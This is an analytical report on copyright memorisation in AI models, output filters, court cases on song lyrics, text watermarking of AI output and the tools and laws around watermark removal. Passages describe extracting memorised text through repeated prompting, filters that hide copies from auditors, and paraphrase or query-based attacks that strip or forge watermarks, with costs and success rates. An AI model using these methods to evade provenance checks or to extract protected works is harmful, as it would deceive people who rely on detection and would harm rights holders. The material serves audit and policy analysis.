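### Proofs that copying remains possible

Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that near access-free models can still reproduce training data word for word. One proof uses a prompt that describes only a work's ideas, which copyright doesn't protect. Cohen's example is a request for rhyming advice about proceeding in life, which describes Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!*

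Suppose the first model was trained on the half of the data that contains the book and always responds to this prompt with the full text. The second model was not trained on the book, but it gives every possible text some tiny probability, say one in a trillion for the book. The smaller of the two probabilities is then one in a trillion for the book and zero for every other text, because the first model never outputs anything else. Rescaling raises the book's probability to 100 percent.

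This is consistent with Vyas and colleagues' theorem, which allows k to vary from prompt to prompt. Here k is about 40, so the guarantee permits a trillionfold increase. A low fixed limit on k would rule out this trick, but Cohen's other proof shows that a user can get around even a very low limit by asking many questions.

For example, suppose a model answers every prompt with 0 or 1, and the safe model tosses a fair coin. With k = 0.1, the rule allows the real model to give the correct digit of a stored text up to 53.6 percent of the time (2^0.1 × 50 percent). One answer reveals almost nothing. But if the user asks for the same digit 10,000 times, the correct answer should come up about 5,360 times, compared with 5,000, plus or minus about 50, by chance. The user can recover the whole text by repeating this for each digit, although no single answer breaks the rule.

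Cohen designed these models to break the definition, and says that near access-freeness may still be useful in many natural settings. Some experimental evidence suggests otherwise. Cohen describes VA3, an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi (2024) in which repeated prompting reliably made an image generator with this kind of filter produce a chosen work. The result isn't conclusive, because the filter they tested differed from the original.

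Cohen also raises a legal objection, taken from Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, that copying a work from one source isn't excused just because the copier would otherwise have found it elsewhere. So if a safe model learned the work from a duplicate, an output's closeness to that model doesn't show that the output is lawful.

### A clean room for users

Cohen's alternative takes its name from clean-room design, in which engineers build a compatible product from a description without seeing the original. Cohen imagines a user with a model whose training data excludes one protected work and everything derived from it. The user is blameless at level β if, whichever work is excluded, they have at most a β chance of producing something substantially similar to that work or to any other protected work the model had no access to. Training provides clean-room protection if every blameless user has at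 most a κ chance of copying when using the real model. The definition covers the user's finished work, so it also limits what someone can extract through many prompts.

Cohen proves that this protection is possible if the provider trains with differential privacy and uses a "golden" dataset. Under differential privacy, any one training item can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance that the calculation below leaves out. A dataset is golden if no protected work is the source of more than one item in it. It could contain the *Abbey Road* album cover or one parody of it, but not both.

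If the data gives access to N protected works, the guarantee is roughly

κ ≈ e^ε × N × β.

With ε = 5 and N = 200,000, the multiplier is about 30 million. A user with a one-in-a-billion chance of copying in the clean room therefore has at most a 3 percent chance with the real model. For a user with a one-in-a-million chance, the bound exceeds 100 percent and so guarantees nothing. Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user could achieve a clean-room chance, β, somewhere around these two values. In Cohen's own example, one in a million is enough for someone writing a wedding toast who accepts a 10 percent risk, but the formula requires about 3 in a billion. Cohen considers the factor N far too pessimistic and expects better bounds.

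These conditions are hard to meet. Cohen calls a golden dataset large enough to train a general-purpose model from scratch "hopeless", but thinks one with tens of thousands of items is feasible for adapting an existing model. In that case, the guarantee would cover only the added data. Nobody, including the user, can check whether a user is blameless. Cohen therefore proposes a simpler rule for who pays when copying occurs. The provider pays if the copied work appears too often in the training data, which experts can check.

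### Preventing copying or preventing its detection

A provider's report that no output matched a protected work doesn't show that its filter prevents copying. The report would be true if the filter made the model write a different song, but it would also be true if the filter let the same song through with every tenth word changed, because the filter's own test would no longer detect the copy.

A better test examines the released outputs with a measure the filter doesn't use, and preferably with human readers too. If exact matches fall to zero but readers recognise the song as often as before, the filter is hiding copies. Ippolito and colleagues provided partial evidence of this kind by using similarity measures that didn't depend on exact runs of text.

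Readers may also recognise features that many songs share. Comparing the outputs with those of a model trained without the song would help distinguish these features from copying. If 30 of 1,000 released outputs resemble the song and none of the other model's 1,000 outputs do, the filter hasn't prevented copying. If each model produces two such outputs, the resemblance probably comes from common features. The other model's training data must exclude every copy of the lyrics, including cover versions.

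The provider's records of blocked outputs are useful but can be ambiguous. A large number of blocked copies shows that the model readily reproduces protected works and that the filter catches some of the copies. A small number could mean that the model rarely copies or that the filter rarely recognises a copy. To tell which, an auditor would need to test the model with the filter off.

Even a filter that removes every trace of a song from the outputs leaves the model unchanged. If the model has memorised the song, the filter mainly prevents outsiders from finding out. Courts have begun to decide whether a memorised song is itself an unlawful copy.

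### How courts have treated output filters

In October 2023, music publishers including Concord and companies in the Universal Music group sued Anthropic over song lyrics. They asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues, covering Claude's outputs and the training of future models. The parties settled the request about outputs by agreement. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025) requires Anthropic to maintain its existing "guardrails" and apply them consistently to new models. Anthropic may change them only if they remain about as effective. If publishers report that lyrics are getting through, Anthropic must investigate and explain how it will fix the problem or say that it won't.

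The agreement does not specify how similar an output may be to a lyric. Universal described it as "effectively acknowledging the merits of our claims", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Universal Music, Concord Music, ABKCO welcome court-approved guardrails in Anthropic AI dispute*. But under its terms, nothing in the order is an admission of liability, and the dispute over training remains open. The court later refused the rest of the injunction, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025).

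The guardrails didn't end the dispute over outputs. Loeb & Loeb reported in October 2025 that the court had allowed a claim that Anthropic is liable for users who prompt Claude for lyrics. The publishers argued that Anthropic earns money from each such request. The court decided only that the allegation was plausible enough to proceed.

A German court went further and treated the model and its outputs as separate infringements. GEMA, which manages music rights for songwriters and publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. GEMA's lawyers had obtained them from ChatGPT with simple questions, such as what the words of a song were. OpenAI replied that it took many measures to prevent such outputs but couldn't rule them out completely, because nobody can make a trained model forget a particular text.

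In *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025), the Munich Regional Court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the song lyrics at issue in its models and, separately, in its outputs. It held that memorised lyrics are copies even though they exist only as numbers spread across the model. According to the English extracts from datenrecht.ch's *Vervielfältigung bei einer reproduzierbaren Memorisierung in einem LLM*, it is enough that the model can reproduce them. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) explains that Germany's exception for text and data mining covers copies made in assembling training data, but not those that result from training the model.

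An output filter could satisfy the second order but not the first. Filters that make only small changes are unlikely to comply with the judgment, because slightly modified outputs still count as reproductions, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *A landmark decision in Munich*. The court held OpenAI responsible for these outputs, although responsibility can pass to a user who deliberately provokes an infringing output. The tracker entry *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending before Munich's higher regional court.

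The court compared ChatGPT's answers with the originals and concluded that the model had memorised the lyrics. A better filter would have blocked those answers and deprived GEMA of its main evidence, while leaving the copies in the model. An expert might still find them, but only with access to the probabilities the model assigns to each word. According to the judgment, researchers can use these probabilities to detect memorised text even without the training data.

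The same court ruled against the music generator Suno in July 2026. GEMA's side had entered the original lyrics of six songs with a title and a style, 338 times in all, and selected the outputs that showed the infringement most clearly. Suno said it now had a filter to stop users from entering protected lyrics word for word. GEMA replied that Suno had added its safeguards only after the lawsuit began, and that they prevented reproduction in outputs but did not change what the model had memorised. The court issued separate orders against copying the songs for training, storing them in the model and reproducing altered versions in outputs (LG München I, 2026). A filter that blocks lyrics typed by a user addresses only the order on outputs, and only one of the ways such outputs can arise.

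The US case *Bartz v. Anthropic* concerned how Anthropic obtained and used books as training data. The plaintiffs didn't allege that Claude had given users infringing copies, so the June 2025 ruling didn't decide whether a filter can excuse copying in outputs. The judge refused to decide before trial that Anthropic's use of pirated book collections was lawful. But Suno's lawyers cite the ruling, along with *Kadrey v. Meta*, to argue that training a generative model is a highly "transformative" use. Transformative use favours the developer under fair use, the US doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying.

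### Can a later filter cure unlawful training?

Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that filtering a model's outputs can't undo copyright infringement. They assume the best case for the developer, in which filtering or "unlearning" makes the outputs statistically identical to those of a model retrained without the disputed works. Even then, they say, the infringement was complete when the developer copied the works without permission. They accept that a filter may reduce damages, just as a thief who returns stolen property may get a lighter sentence but has still committed theft.

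They also argue that the model remains a copy as long as any technical means can recover the work from it, whether or not ordinary users can. Separately, a company that trains a commercial model on data licensed only for research has broken the licence, whatever the model produces. Since the company keeps the savings and head start it gained from the data, courts may order it to give up its profits or even the model. Utsunomiya and colleagues recommend that developers keep checkable records and save earlier versions of a model, so they can retrain from a version that predates the disputed data.

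The best reply disputes their premise that training on protected works without permission is itself infringement. If fair use covers the training, there is no infringement to cure. A filter may also help establish fair use, because US courts consider the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original, and a model that never reproduces a book is less likely to replace it. Suno made a version of this argument, but the Munich court, which had to apply US law to the training, ruled against the company. Vyas and colleagues suggest that even a model whose weights encode its entire training set may not infringe if it never produces anything similar to a protected work.

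This reply is strongest in the United States, for works that the developer obtained lawfully and a filter that was in place from the start. It doesn't help a developer who downloaded pirated books or broke a licence, because a filter doesn't change how the works were obtained or used. In Germany it conflicts with the Munich rulings on memorised works, although in the OpenAI case simple questions were enough to retrieve the lyrics. A court would face a harder question if nobody outside the company could retrieve the work and only an expert with access to the model could show that it was there.

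## What has been observed since AI text began to be watermarked

Laboratory experiments show that people can remove a text watermark, but not how many people try or how often they succeed in everyday use. Most of the field evidence dates from August 2026, when Anthropic announced a watermark for Claude and within days developers released tools to remove it. The evidence of demand for removal is fairly good, but there is almost no evidence on whether the tools work.

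### OpenAI's earlier decision

OpenAI developed a text watermark years before it used one. In 2024, insiders said the detector was 99.9 percent effective when it had enough text, according to The Decoder. OpenAI held the watermark back, partly because it considered the mark "trivial" to bypass. The Decoder reports that the detector still worked after small changes to the text but worked less well after translation or rewriting by another model. OpenAI also worried about non-native English speakers who use ChatGPT to improve their writing, and about the number of false accusations that even a low error rate would produce across a large volume of text. It prioritized marking images and audio instead, as it explained in an August 2024 update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024).

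The opinions of ChatGPT users may have mattered too. Van der Watt's *OpenAI hesitant to release accurate ChatGPT text detector* reports that people supported an AI detection tool by four to one in a global survey commissioned by OpenAI. But Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic To Mark Claude Text & Files Under EU AI Act Code* reports that almost 30 percent of ChatGPT users in a company survey said they would use it less if it added a watermark. The two results are compatible, because a person can want other people's AI text to be identifiable and still object to a mark on their own. Both surveys asked about intentions, so neither shows how many users would actually have left. A provider that adds a mark also risks losing customers to rivals that don't, and a legal duty on all providers reduces that risk.

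### The reaction to Claude's watermark

Anthropic disclosed its watermarking plan in August 2026 by updating its help pages, without a product announcement, as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg points out. Users couldn't turn the watermark off, and it would apply worldwide. On 14 August, Anthropic explained that it didn't yet have a durable way to limit the mark to one region.

Many of the objections came from writers who use Claude to edit their own work and didn't want the result watermarked. Some subscribers cancelled, according to Business Insider reporting relayed in *Anthropic's AI watermark has already spawned tools to remove it* (Stanciuc, 2026). Without a count of cancellations, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the loss approached the 30 percent in OpenAI's survey.

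US searches for "AI watermark remover" rose by 60 percent in a week, according to Google Trends. The figure is relative, so the increase could be a few hundred searches or many thousands.

Guillaume Meyer, a Paris entrepreneur who objects to watermarking as a technique, built the most popular remover. He released it as open source within days of the announcement and said the first version took about five hours to build. By 19 August, it had more than 14,000 stars on GitHub. Other developers followed, including Sabrina Ramonov, who teaches entrepreneurs about AI and offered a free browser-based remover, according to IT之家's *Anthropic推出AI文本水印后，各类去水印工具开始涌现* (2026).

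### Popularity and proof

A GitHub star is similar to a "like" on social media. The person giving it may never have run the program, and people who run it without an account can't star it. The star counts are therefore good evidence that Meyer's project attracted attention, but a poor measure of how many people used it.

Some coverage treated this attention as proof that the remover worked. On 17 August, when a remover had reached 11,000 stars, the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr (36氪) published *Claude水印一夜变废纸* ("Claude's watermark turns to waste paper overnight") (2026).

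When the remover first became popular, it probably couldn't do what the headline implied. SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic's Claude update* (2026), a summary of reporting by Bleeping Computer from 13 August, describes a project that already had more than 4,500 stars. It reports that removing the mark would require substantial rewriting of the text, and that Meyer and some other developers admitted their tools couldn't yet do this. By 19 August, Stanciuc was describing a version that did rewrite the text, but with no guarantee that the watermark was gone.

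Many of the tools removed only metadata or hidden characters. Stripping metadata can remove a Content Credential, so those tools may do part of what they advertise. But Anthropic says that Claude's text watermark uses no hidden characters and lies entirely in the choice of words, so it is clear even without a detector that a tool that doesn't change the words can't remove it.

Early users who ran Claude essays through a watermark remover and concluded that the results were clean may have started with unmarked essays, because Claude may not have been marking text yet. Newly launched models had to support marking from 2 August, though several reports gave that date as the start of marking itself. As of 13 August, Anthropic hadn't named any model whose text carried the mark, according to Search Engine Journal's *Claude's Watermark Confirms AI Output, Not Authorship*. The next day, Anthropic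 was still writing about what "future Claude models" would do.

### Who marks text now and who can check it

Coverage has grown quickly since then. The table shows where three large providers stood in early December 2026, except that the details for Google are from August.

| Provider | Text that carries a watermark | Who can check text for it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Output of 19 listed Claude models, worldwide | Eligible organisations and selected businesses |
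| OpenAI | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex output in the EU, and output for business customers elsewhere who switch it on | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
| Google | Text from the Gemini app and website | No public checker for text |

Anthropic's list includes models it released before August, which had an EU deadline of 2 December, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection*. Some non-default settings can make the mark unreliable in six of the older models. Text from one of these six may therefore lack a mark because of a developer's ordinary choice of settings.

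Anthropic's text detector is still in private preview. The company's public tool, which it describes in *Check if a file was made with Claude*, reads Content Credentials on files and doesn't check text. Stellman reported on 20 November that most people still couldn't test a passage for Claude's mark.

OpenAI announced its own text watermark, textGrain, on 5 October. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, it calls text watermarking an early technology with "significant limitations". Its detector reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that the company keeps the detector off the public web because of the risk of missed marks and false positives. OpenAI's tools for checking images and audio are public.

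OpenAI also published detection rates, which Anthropic's explanations of Claude's watermark don't include. With a target false positive rate of 1 percent, the detector found the mark in about 80 percent of 200-token passages on psychology and 95 percent of 400-token ones. It did considerably worse on mathematics, where the model has fewer words to choose from. Insiders mentioned a higher rate, 99.9 percent, in 2024, but that figure is difficult to compare because it assumed enough text and came without a false positive rate.

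*AI写的字，开始自带"暗号"* (樊, 2026), a China Science Daily interview with textGrain's lead author, Li Xiang, reports that replacing 10 percent of the words in 400-token texts with synonyms reduced detection of the watermark from 92 to 66 percent, and replacing 25 percent reduced it to 17 percent. If the detector's scores follow a bell curve with the same spread each time, the first change removed about 27 percent of the average signal and the second about 63 percent. These losses are about what one would expect if each replacement also spoiled the watermark in the next two or three words.

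These are the most informative figures any provider has given for a deployed text watermark, but they come from OpenAI's own tests. They describe what happens when someone edits a text by a known amount, not how much people edit in practice. Li himself regards the watermark as a lead for further checking and says it can't establish how much of a text a person wrote.

### Whether anyone has tested the removers

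Approved researchers could now run the popular watermark removers on marked text and submit the output to the providers' detectors. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test.

A useful test would run the detector on every passage both before and after the remover changes it. OpenAI's detector misses about a fifth of unedited 200-token passages, so if 100 people each tried a tool that did nothing on one such passage, about 20 could honestly report that it worked. The test would also need readers to compare the meaning of the two versions.

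The evidence so far comes from tests of other watermarks. Alex Cui, a co-founder of GPTZero, reported in August that heavy paraphrasing could remove text watermarks and that free tools had bypassed SynthID. He tested other systems because Anthropic had not released a detector. GPTZero has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells a forensic detector and has argued since 2024 that such products are still needed alongside watermarks. Jonas Geiping, who helped develop the green-list scheme and has no known competing product, was more cautious. He told Search Engine Journal that some paraphrases remove a mark and others don't, and that removing one from a long document takes more than a light rewrite.

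The cost of removing a watermark is unlikely to stop anyone. Search Engine Journal reports that researchers at ETH Zurich queried watermarked models and learned enough about the marks to remove or forge them. This cost less than $50, and the attacks succeeded more than 80 percent of the time on average. In 2025, another team reported near-complete removal of seven watermarks at $0.88 per million tokens, or less than a tenth of a cent for a 1,000-token essay. Neither team tested Claude's watermark. Since that watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which paraphrasing severely weakened in several experiments, a capable rewriting tool would probably remove it from many short texts.

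### Visible marks on images and video

A provider can also remove one of its own marks and keep the others. On 14 August 2026, Google announced that users of Gemini and its film-making tool Flow could turn off the visible watermark on generated images, videos and songs. Thurrott quotes Google vice president Josh Woodward as saying the option applies everywhere except in countries where the law requires a visible mark. The invisible SynthID watermark and the C2PA metadata "will always stay embedded in the background", according to Google's announcement, as reproduced by Android Authority. Search Engine Journal's *Google Lets You Turn Off Visible Watermarks In Gemini* adds that the option would come to Google Search next.

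The option to leave the visible logo off Gemini images doesn't make them harder to trace for anyone who runs a check. It matters for people who don't, since they can see a visible mark while scrolling but must become suspicious before looking for an invisible one. On the other hand, people who merely find the logo ugly no longer need a third-party remover, which might also strip the metadata. A missing logo is also no longer a sign that someone tampered with a Gemini image.

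OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 put a visible cartoon cloud logo on every video. In October 2025, 404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web* tested three of about half a dozen websites that offered to remove the logo, and all three removed it without leaving an obvious trace. Three websites are a small sample, but each result is easy to verify by eye, so this is much better evidence than the claims about text removers. The test covered only the logo and doesn't establish whether any invisible mark survived.

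### Platforms and documented misuse

A mark that survives editing helps readers only if someone checks for it. The platforms that have started to identify AI text mostly use methods other than watermark detection. Axios reports that the newsletter service Substack has integrated a forensic detector from Pangram, and that LinkedIn is testing a button for readers to report posts that look like AI "slop". Removing a watermark wouldn't affect either method. Google and Microsoft, which run search engines, have signed the EU code on marking, but as of August no company had said whether it treats marked pages differently in search results.

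An audit of a platform has to measure separately how many marks survive and how many posts show viewers a label. Researchers can upload files with known marks, download them again to check for the marks, and look at each post for a label. A platform might preserve every watermark but display no label, or use a file's metadata to add a label and then strip the metadata. Counting only labels would make the first platform appear to have destroyed the marks, and checking only downloaded files would miss the label on the second.

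The evidence that people want to remove watermarks is stronger than the evidence that removal has caused harm. The experts who spoke to 404 Media feared that easy removal would lead to a new era of scams and disinformation, but this was a warning rather than a documented case. The August reports on tools that remove text watermarks describe developers, objections and cancelled subscriptions, but don't identify a fraud or influence campaign in which someone deliberately removed a watermark.

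Deliberate removal of a watermark from AI text would be difficult to document even if it happened often. An investigator would have to show that the text came from a system that marked its output at the time, and that somebody had removed the mark on purpose, which a missing mark alone can't establish. The best evidence would be a copy of the marked original, a purchase record for a removal service, or messages between the people involved. Police and providers can sometimes obtain these, but journalists and academic researchers rarely can.

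### Evasion that nobody sees

A count of detected watermarks leaves out successful evasion. Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays of about 400 tokens each with OpenAI's detector, which flags 50. If the false positive rate is 1 percent and the detector catches 92 percent of watermarked essays, about 44 of the 1,000 came from a model that watermarks its output. That estimate assumes nobody tried to disguise an essay.

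If half of the students who used the model had replaced a quarter of the words, the detector would catch only 17 percent of the altered essays. The same 50 flags would then correspond to about 75 watermarked essays. If nine in ten had done so, they would correspond to about 170. The university would see 50 flags in all three cases, so a fall in flags from one year to the next could mean that students were using AI less or disguising it better.

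Search trends and star counts don't show what people did with the tools. Anonymous surveys could help, although students may still not admit to cheating. A provider could get better evidence by checking whether unwatermarked essays match the content of its stored outputs, as in the retrieval method that Krishna and colleagues proposed, if users accepted the loss of privacy.

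## What laws and codes say about removing marks

Anthropic began watermarking Claude's text because EU law requires providers to mark AI-generated content. Some developers responded by releasing watermark removers, but the law doesn't mention them or the people who use their tools. China forbids both malicious removal and tools for it. California and India mainly regulate online services. A US Senate bill, the COPIED Act, would forbid removal that furthers an unfair or deceptive practice.

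| Law or code | Limits on removing AI marks | Limits on removal tools |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | No explicit ban | No explicit ban |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Signatories must try to preserve metadata and must prohibit its removal in their terms | Signatories may not offer or promote them |
| California AI Transparency Act | Large online platforms may not knowingly strip provenance data from 2027 | No ban |
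| China's 2025 labelling Measures | Nobody may remove labels maliciously | Nobody may provide tools or services for malicious removal |
| India's 2026 rules | Services that create synthetic media may not enable removal | Only as a feature of those services |
| US COPIED Act (bill) | Nobody could remove marks to further an unfair or deceptive practice | No ban |

### Providers in the EU

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to ensure that AI-generated text, images, audio and video are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". As far as is technically feasible, given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art, their methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable".

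The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems. The final text of an amendment to the Act (Council of the EU, 2026) gave providers until 2 December to make older systems comply. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The lower figure applies to small companies, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million would pay at most €60,000.

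The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which aren't binding, treat a measure as "technically feasible" if providers can implement it with currently available technology. The test is objective, so a provider can't cite its own lack of money or skill, although it can cite the general cost of a method. It must follow the field's accepted good practice but doesn't have to adopt experimental research. No provider has shown that its text watermark survives heavy paraphrasing, so a provider probably isn't in breach just because such paraphrasing removes its mark. That could change, because providers have to update their methods as the technology improves.

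The guidelines define robustness to include "adversarial attacks", but their sections on marking and enforcement don't forbid removing a mark and have no separate rule on systems designed to avoid detection. A provider that built its generator to escape detection would still break the basic duty to make its output detectable. So would a provider that generated several texts and released only those its own watermark detector missed. A company that disabled the watermark in someone else's system and offered the modified system under its own name would probably become a provider too, with the same duty to mark, which an open-source licence doesn't remove.

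### What the EU Code of Practice adds

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, June 2026) sets out specific measures that providers can adopt voluntarily. The first list of signatories had more than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, according to 高雅's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). Signing isn't conclusive proof of compliance, but regulators will concentrate on whether signatories follow the Code. Providers that don't sign have to show that their own methods meet the legal standard, and can expect more requests for information.

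Signatories must generally mark images, audio, video and text in files such as PDFs with both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. The drafters required two layers because no single method yet meets all four legal requirements. A provider may use one method if it can prove that the method works at least as well. Providers may also keep logs or fingerprints of their output, but can't rely on them alone. These records would allow the kind of retrieval that Krishna and colleagues proposed.

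Free-form text, such as a chatbot's reply, can't carry metadata, so the Code accepts a watermark alone. It exempts "very short text" but requires a watermark in text longer than 200 tokens. It recognizes that the watermark may be less reliable at this length than in very long text. OpenAI's tests suggest that a signatory could watermark text of this length as required and still fail to detect the watermark in many unedited passages.

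Measure 1.2 requires signatories to make their best efforts to keep a recognisable metadata mark in the output when a user gives their system a file that carries one. There are exceptions for legitimate processing, such as security audits and research. Signatories must also use their terms or documentation to prohibit others from intentionally removing or tampering with metadata. For open-source systems, a notice recommending this as best practice is enough. Neither provision covers watermarks, so a signatory can comply without prohibiting users from paraphrasing a text to remove its watermark.

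Another part of Measure 1.2 does cover watermarks. It bars signatories from offering or advertising "tools whose purpose is to circumvent the machine-readable markings". General chatbots can remove watermarks by rewriting text, but the ban doesn't cover them because they have other purposes.

Measure 3.3 requires marks and detectors to keep working after common alterations, as far as technically feasible. Its examples include screenshots, word substitution, paraphrasing and repeated translation. Signatories must also assess how well their methods resist malicious behaviour, such as "copying, removal, regeneration, and modification attacks".

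The Code sets no minimum detection rate for any of these. Each signatory decides which attacks are plausible threats and may rely on internal tests until recognised benchmarks exist, although regulators can review the results. So a text watermark like OpenAI's, which usually becomes undetectable after moderate synonym replacement, doesn't fail any numerical standard. To find a breach, a regulator would probably have to show that a feasible alternative worked better without causing more false positives or other problems.

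Signatories to the Code must provide free detectors, and must open them to the general public if the public might see the content. The Code makes an exception for free-form text, because the results can be unreliable. Until better detectors become standard, providers may limit access to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists and researchers, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together. One option is a public signal in the content that shows which company's detector to use, so that a newspaper wouldn't have to try them all.

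The Code makes forensic detectors optional because its drafters considered them too immature to meet the legal requirements. A provider may use one to look for its own output after someone has removed the mark, and may restrict the results to verified experts. Providers therefore do not have to use a method that could produce many false accusations, but the Code also requires no backup method for detecting text that has lost its watermark.

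### Enforcement so far

National authorities do most of the enforcement, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The EU's AI Office takes over when the same company provides both an AI system and the general-purpose model behind it, as with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. The AI Office can inspect premises, order a company to give it access to a system, and impose daily penalties if the company refuses. The office could therefore test deployed watermarks, which outside researchers have mostly had to study through open-source versions.

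No authority appears to have announced a case under Article 50(2) by early December 2026, only days after the deadline for older systems. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported on 24 November that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, but about safety incidents. *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the Commission has also been investigating the social network X over sexually explicit images made with its Grok tool, but under a different law, the Digital Services Act.

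Many national authorities have been slow to prepare. By March, only eight of the 27 member states had named a contact point to the Commission, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by 高雅. Poland's AI office, which opened on 28 October, was the first national AI enforcement body to be fully set up, according to 凤凰网's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026). The same report says that common EU technical standards for marking were still unfinished when the December deadline passed.

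### Providers in California, China and India

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 942* (2024) created the state's AI Transparency Act, which applies to providers with more than a million monthly users. Images, video and audio from their systems must carry a hidden disclosure that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible. The rule does not cover text. Providers must also require companies that license their systems to keep the disclosure feature working. If a provider learns that a licensee has disabled the feature, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours.

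These duties began in August 2026. The penalty is $5,000 per violation per day, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*. A violation that lasted a year would therefore cost about $1.8 million, far below the EU maximum for the largest providers. SB 1000, a bill pending in August, would remove the threshold that limits the Act to large providers.

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, in force since September 2025, require both explicit labels, which people can see or hear, and implicit labels, which are in the file's data. An implicit label identifies the provider and gives the content a reference number. A provider may leave off the explicit label if a user asks, but must first make the user responsible for labelling and then keep a record of the request for at least six months. An authority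 could use that record to find out who received the file.

India amended its rules for online services in February 2026. The amendment covers realistic synthetic audio, images and video, but not text. Services that let people create such content must label it and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata or another provenance record. They may not let users change, hide or remove the label or the record. This ban goes further than the EU's Measure 1.2 because it is binding and applies to the service's own features as well as its terms of use.

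### Platforms

Social networks and search engines can lose marks when they process files, whatever the provider has done. In the EU, a platform that only distributes other people's content has no duty under Article 50. The Commission's guidelines "strongly" encourage platforms to preserve marks, and the Code encourages signatories that run platforms to preserve metadata. Very large platforms must also reduce systemic risks under the Digital Services Act, which may give them a reason to use the marks.

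California will be stricter from 1 January 2027. *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* says a large online platform may not "knowingly strip any system provenance data or digital signature" if preserving it is technically feasible. A platform that learns its image compression deletes credentials would find it hard to claim later that it didn't know. But the ban covers only data that follows widely adopted specifications from an established standards body, which would probably include C2PA metadata but might not include a company's proprietary watermark.

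From the same date, AB 853 also prohibits websites that host generative AI systems for download from knowingly offering a system that fails to add the required disclosures. This could make it harder to distribute an image generator whose marking function has been removed, but it doesn't affect separate programs that remove marks afterwards.

Chinese platforms must look for marks as well as preserve them. If a file's metadata shows that it is AI-generated, the platform tells viewers so. If there is no such metadata but the uploader declares that AI was used, the platform labels the content as possibly AI-generated. If the platform finds only other traces of AI, it labels the content as suspected of being AI-generated. A post can therefore still be labeled after its metadata is stripped, but labels based on other traces depend on detection methods that can be wrong.

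India's largest social media services must ask users whether an upload is synthetic, check the answer with technical measures, and label synthetic content. The US COPIED Act, which senators reintroduced in April 2025, would ban large platforms from removing or disabling provenance information.

### Users

The AI Act does not regulate people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The Commission's guidelines give the example of "students using AI to write their homework". A student who paraphrases a watermarked essay to hide its origin may break the university's rules, but not the AI Act.

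Under Article 50, organisations and people who use AI professionally must visibly disclose deepfakes and some AI-generated text on matters of public interest. Text that a person has reviewed or an editor controls is exempt if someone takes editorial responsibility for it. These duties apply whether or not the provider's hidden mark is still present. An advertising agency that strips the credential from a deepfake breaks the rule if it doesn't disclose the deepfake to viewers. Removing the watermark from ordinary product descriptions doesn't put the agency in breach of Article 50.

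Chinese law applies directly to the person who removes the mark. No organisation or individual may "maliciously delete, tamper with, forge, or conceal" the required labels, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China further regulates AI-generated content*. The word "maliciously" presumably exempts people who lose a label by accident, for example by taking a screenshot. It is less clear how an authority would treat someone who removes a label because it looks ugly and then shares the picture without mentioning AI.

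The COPIED Act would apply to users only when they knowingly remove provenance information to further an unfair or deceptive practice in commerce. It would cover a seller who disguises AI-generated product photographs, but probably not the student with the essay. California's Act has no comparable rule for individual users.

### Toolmakers

China has the clearest rule for toolmakers. Rules in force since January 2023 already prohibited removing labels by technical means, and the 2025 Measures extended the ban to anyone who provides tools or services for malicious removal. A developer could still argue that a metadata cleaner has legitimate uses, such as keeping a photographer's location private.

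In the EU, whether Article 50 applies to a removal tool depends on how the tool works. A program that deletes metadata with ordinary code isn't an AI system, so Article 50 doesn't apply to it. But a "humaniser" that rewrites text with a language model probably is one, so its maker may be a provider with a duty to mark the rewritten text, which would defeat the purpose of the product.

The toolmaker's best defence is the exception for AI systems that don't substantially alter what the user puts in. The Commission gives "paraphrasing or rewriting text that changes style, structure and meaning" as an example that requires marking. A humaniser changes the style and often the structure but tries to preserve the meaning, so its maker could argue that this description doesn't cover it. But elsewhere in its guidelines, the Commission treats a material change to "meaning, style or intent" as more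 than standard editing, which suggests that a change of style can be enough, though only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

Translation tools are in a much stronger legal position, because the guidelines list AI-generated translation among the exempt alterations. Translation can make a watermark undetectable, so an ordinary translation service can weaken another company's mark without having to add its own. The exemption makes sense for someone translating a letter, but a person who wants to disguise a text can use the same service.

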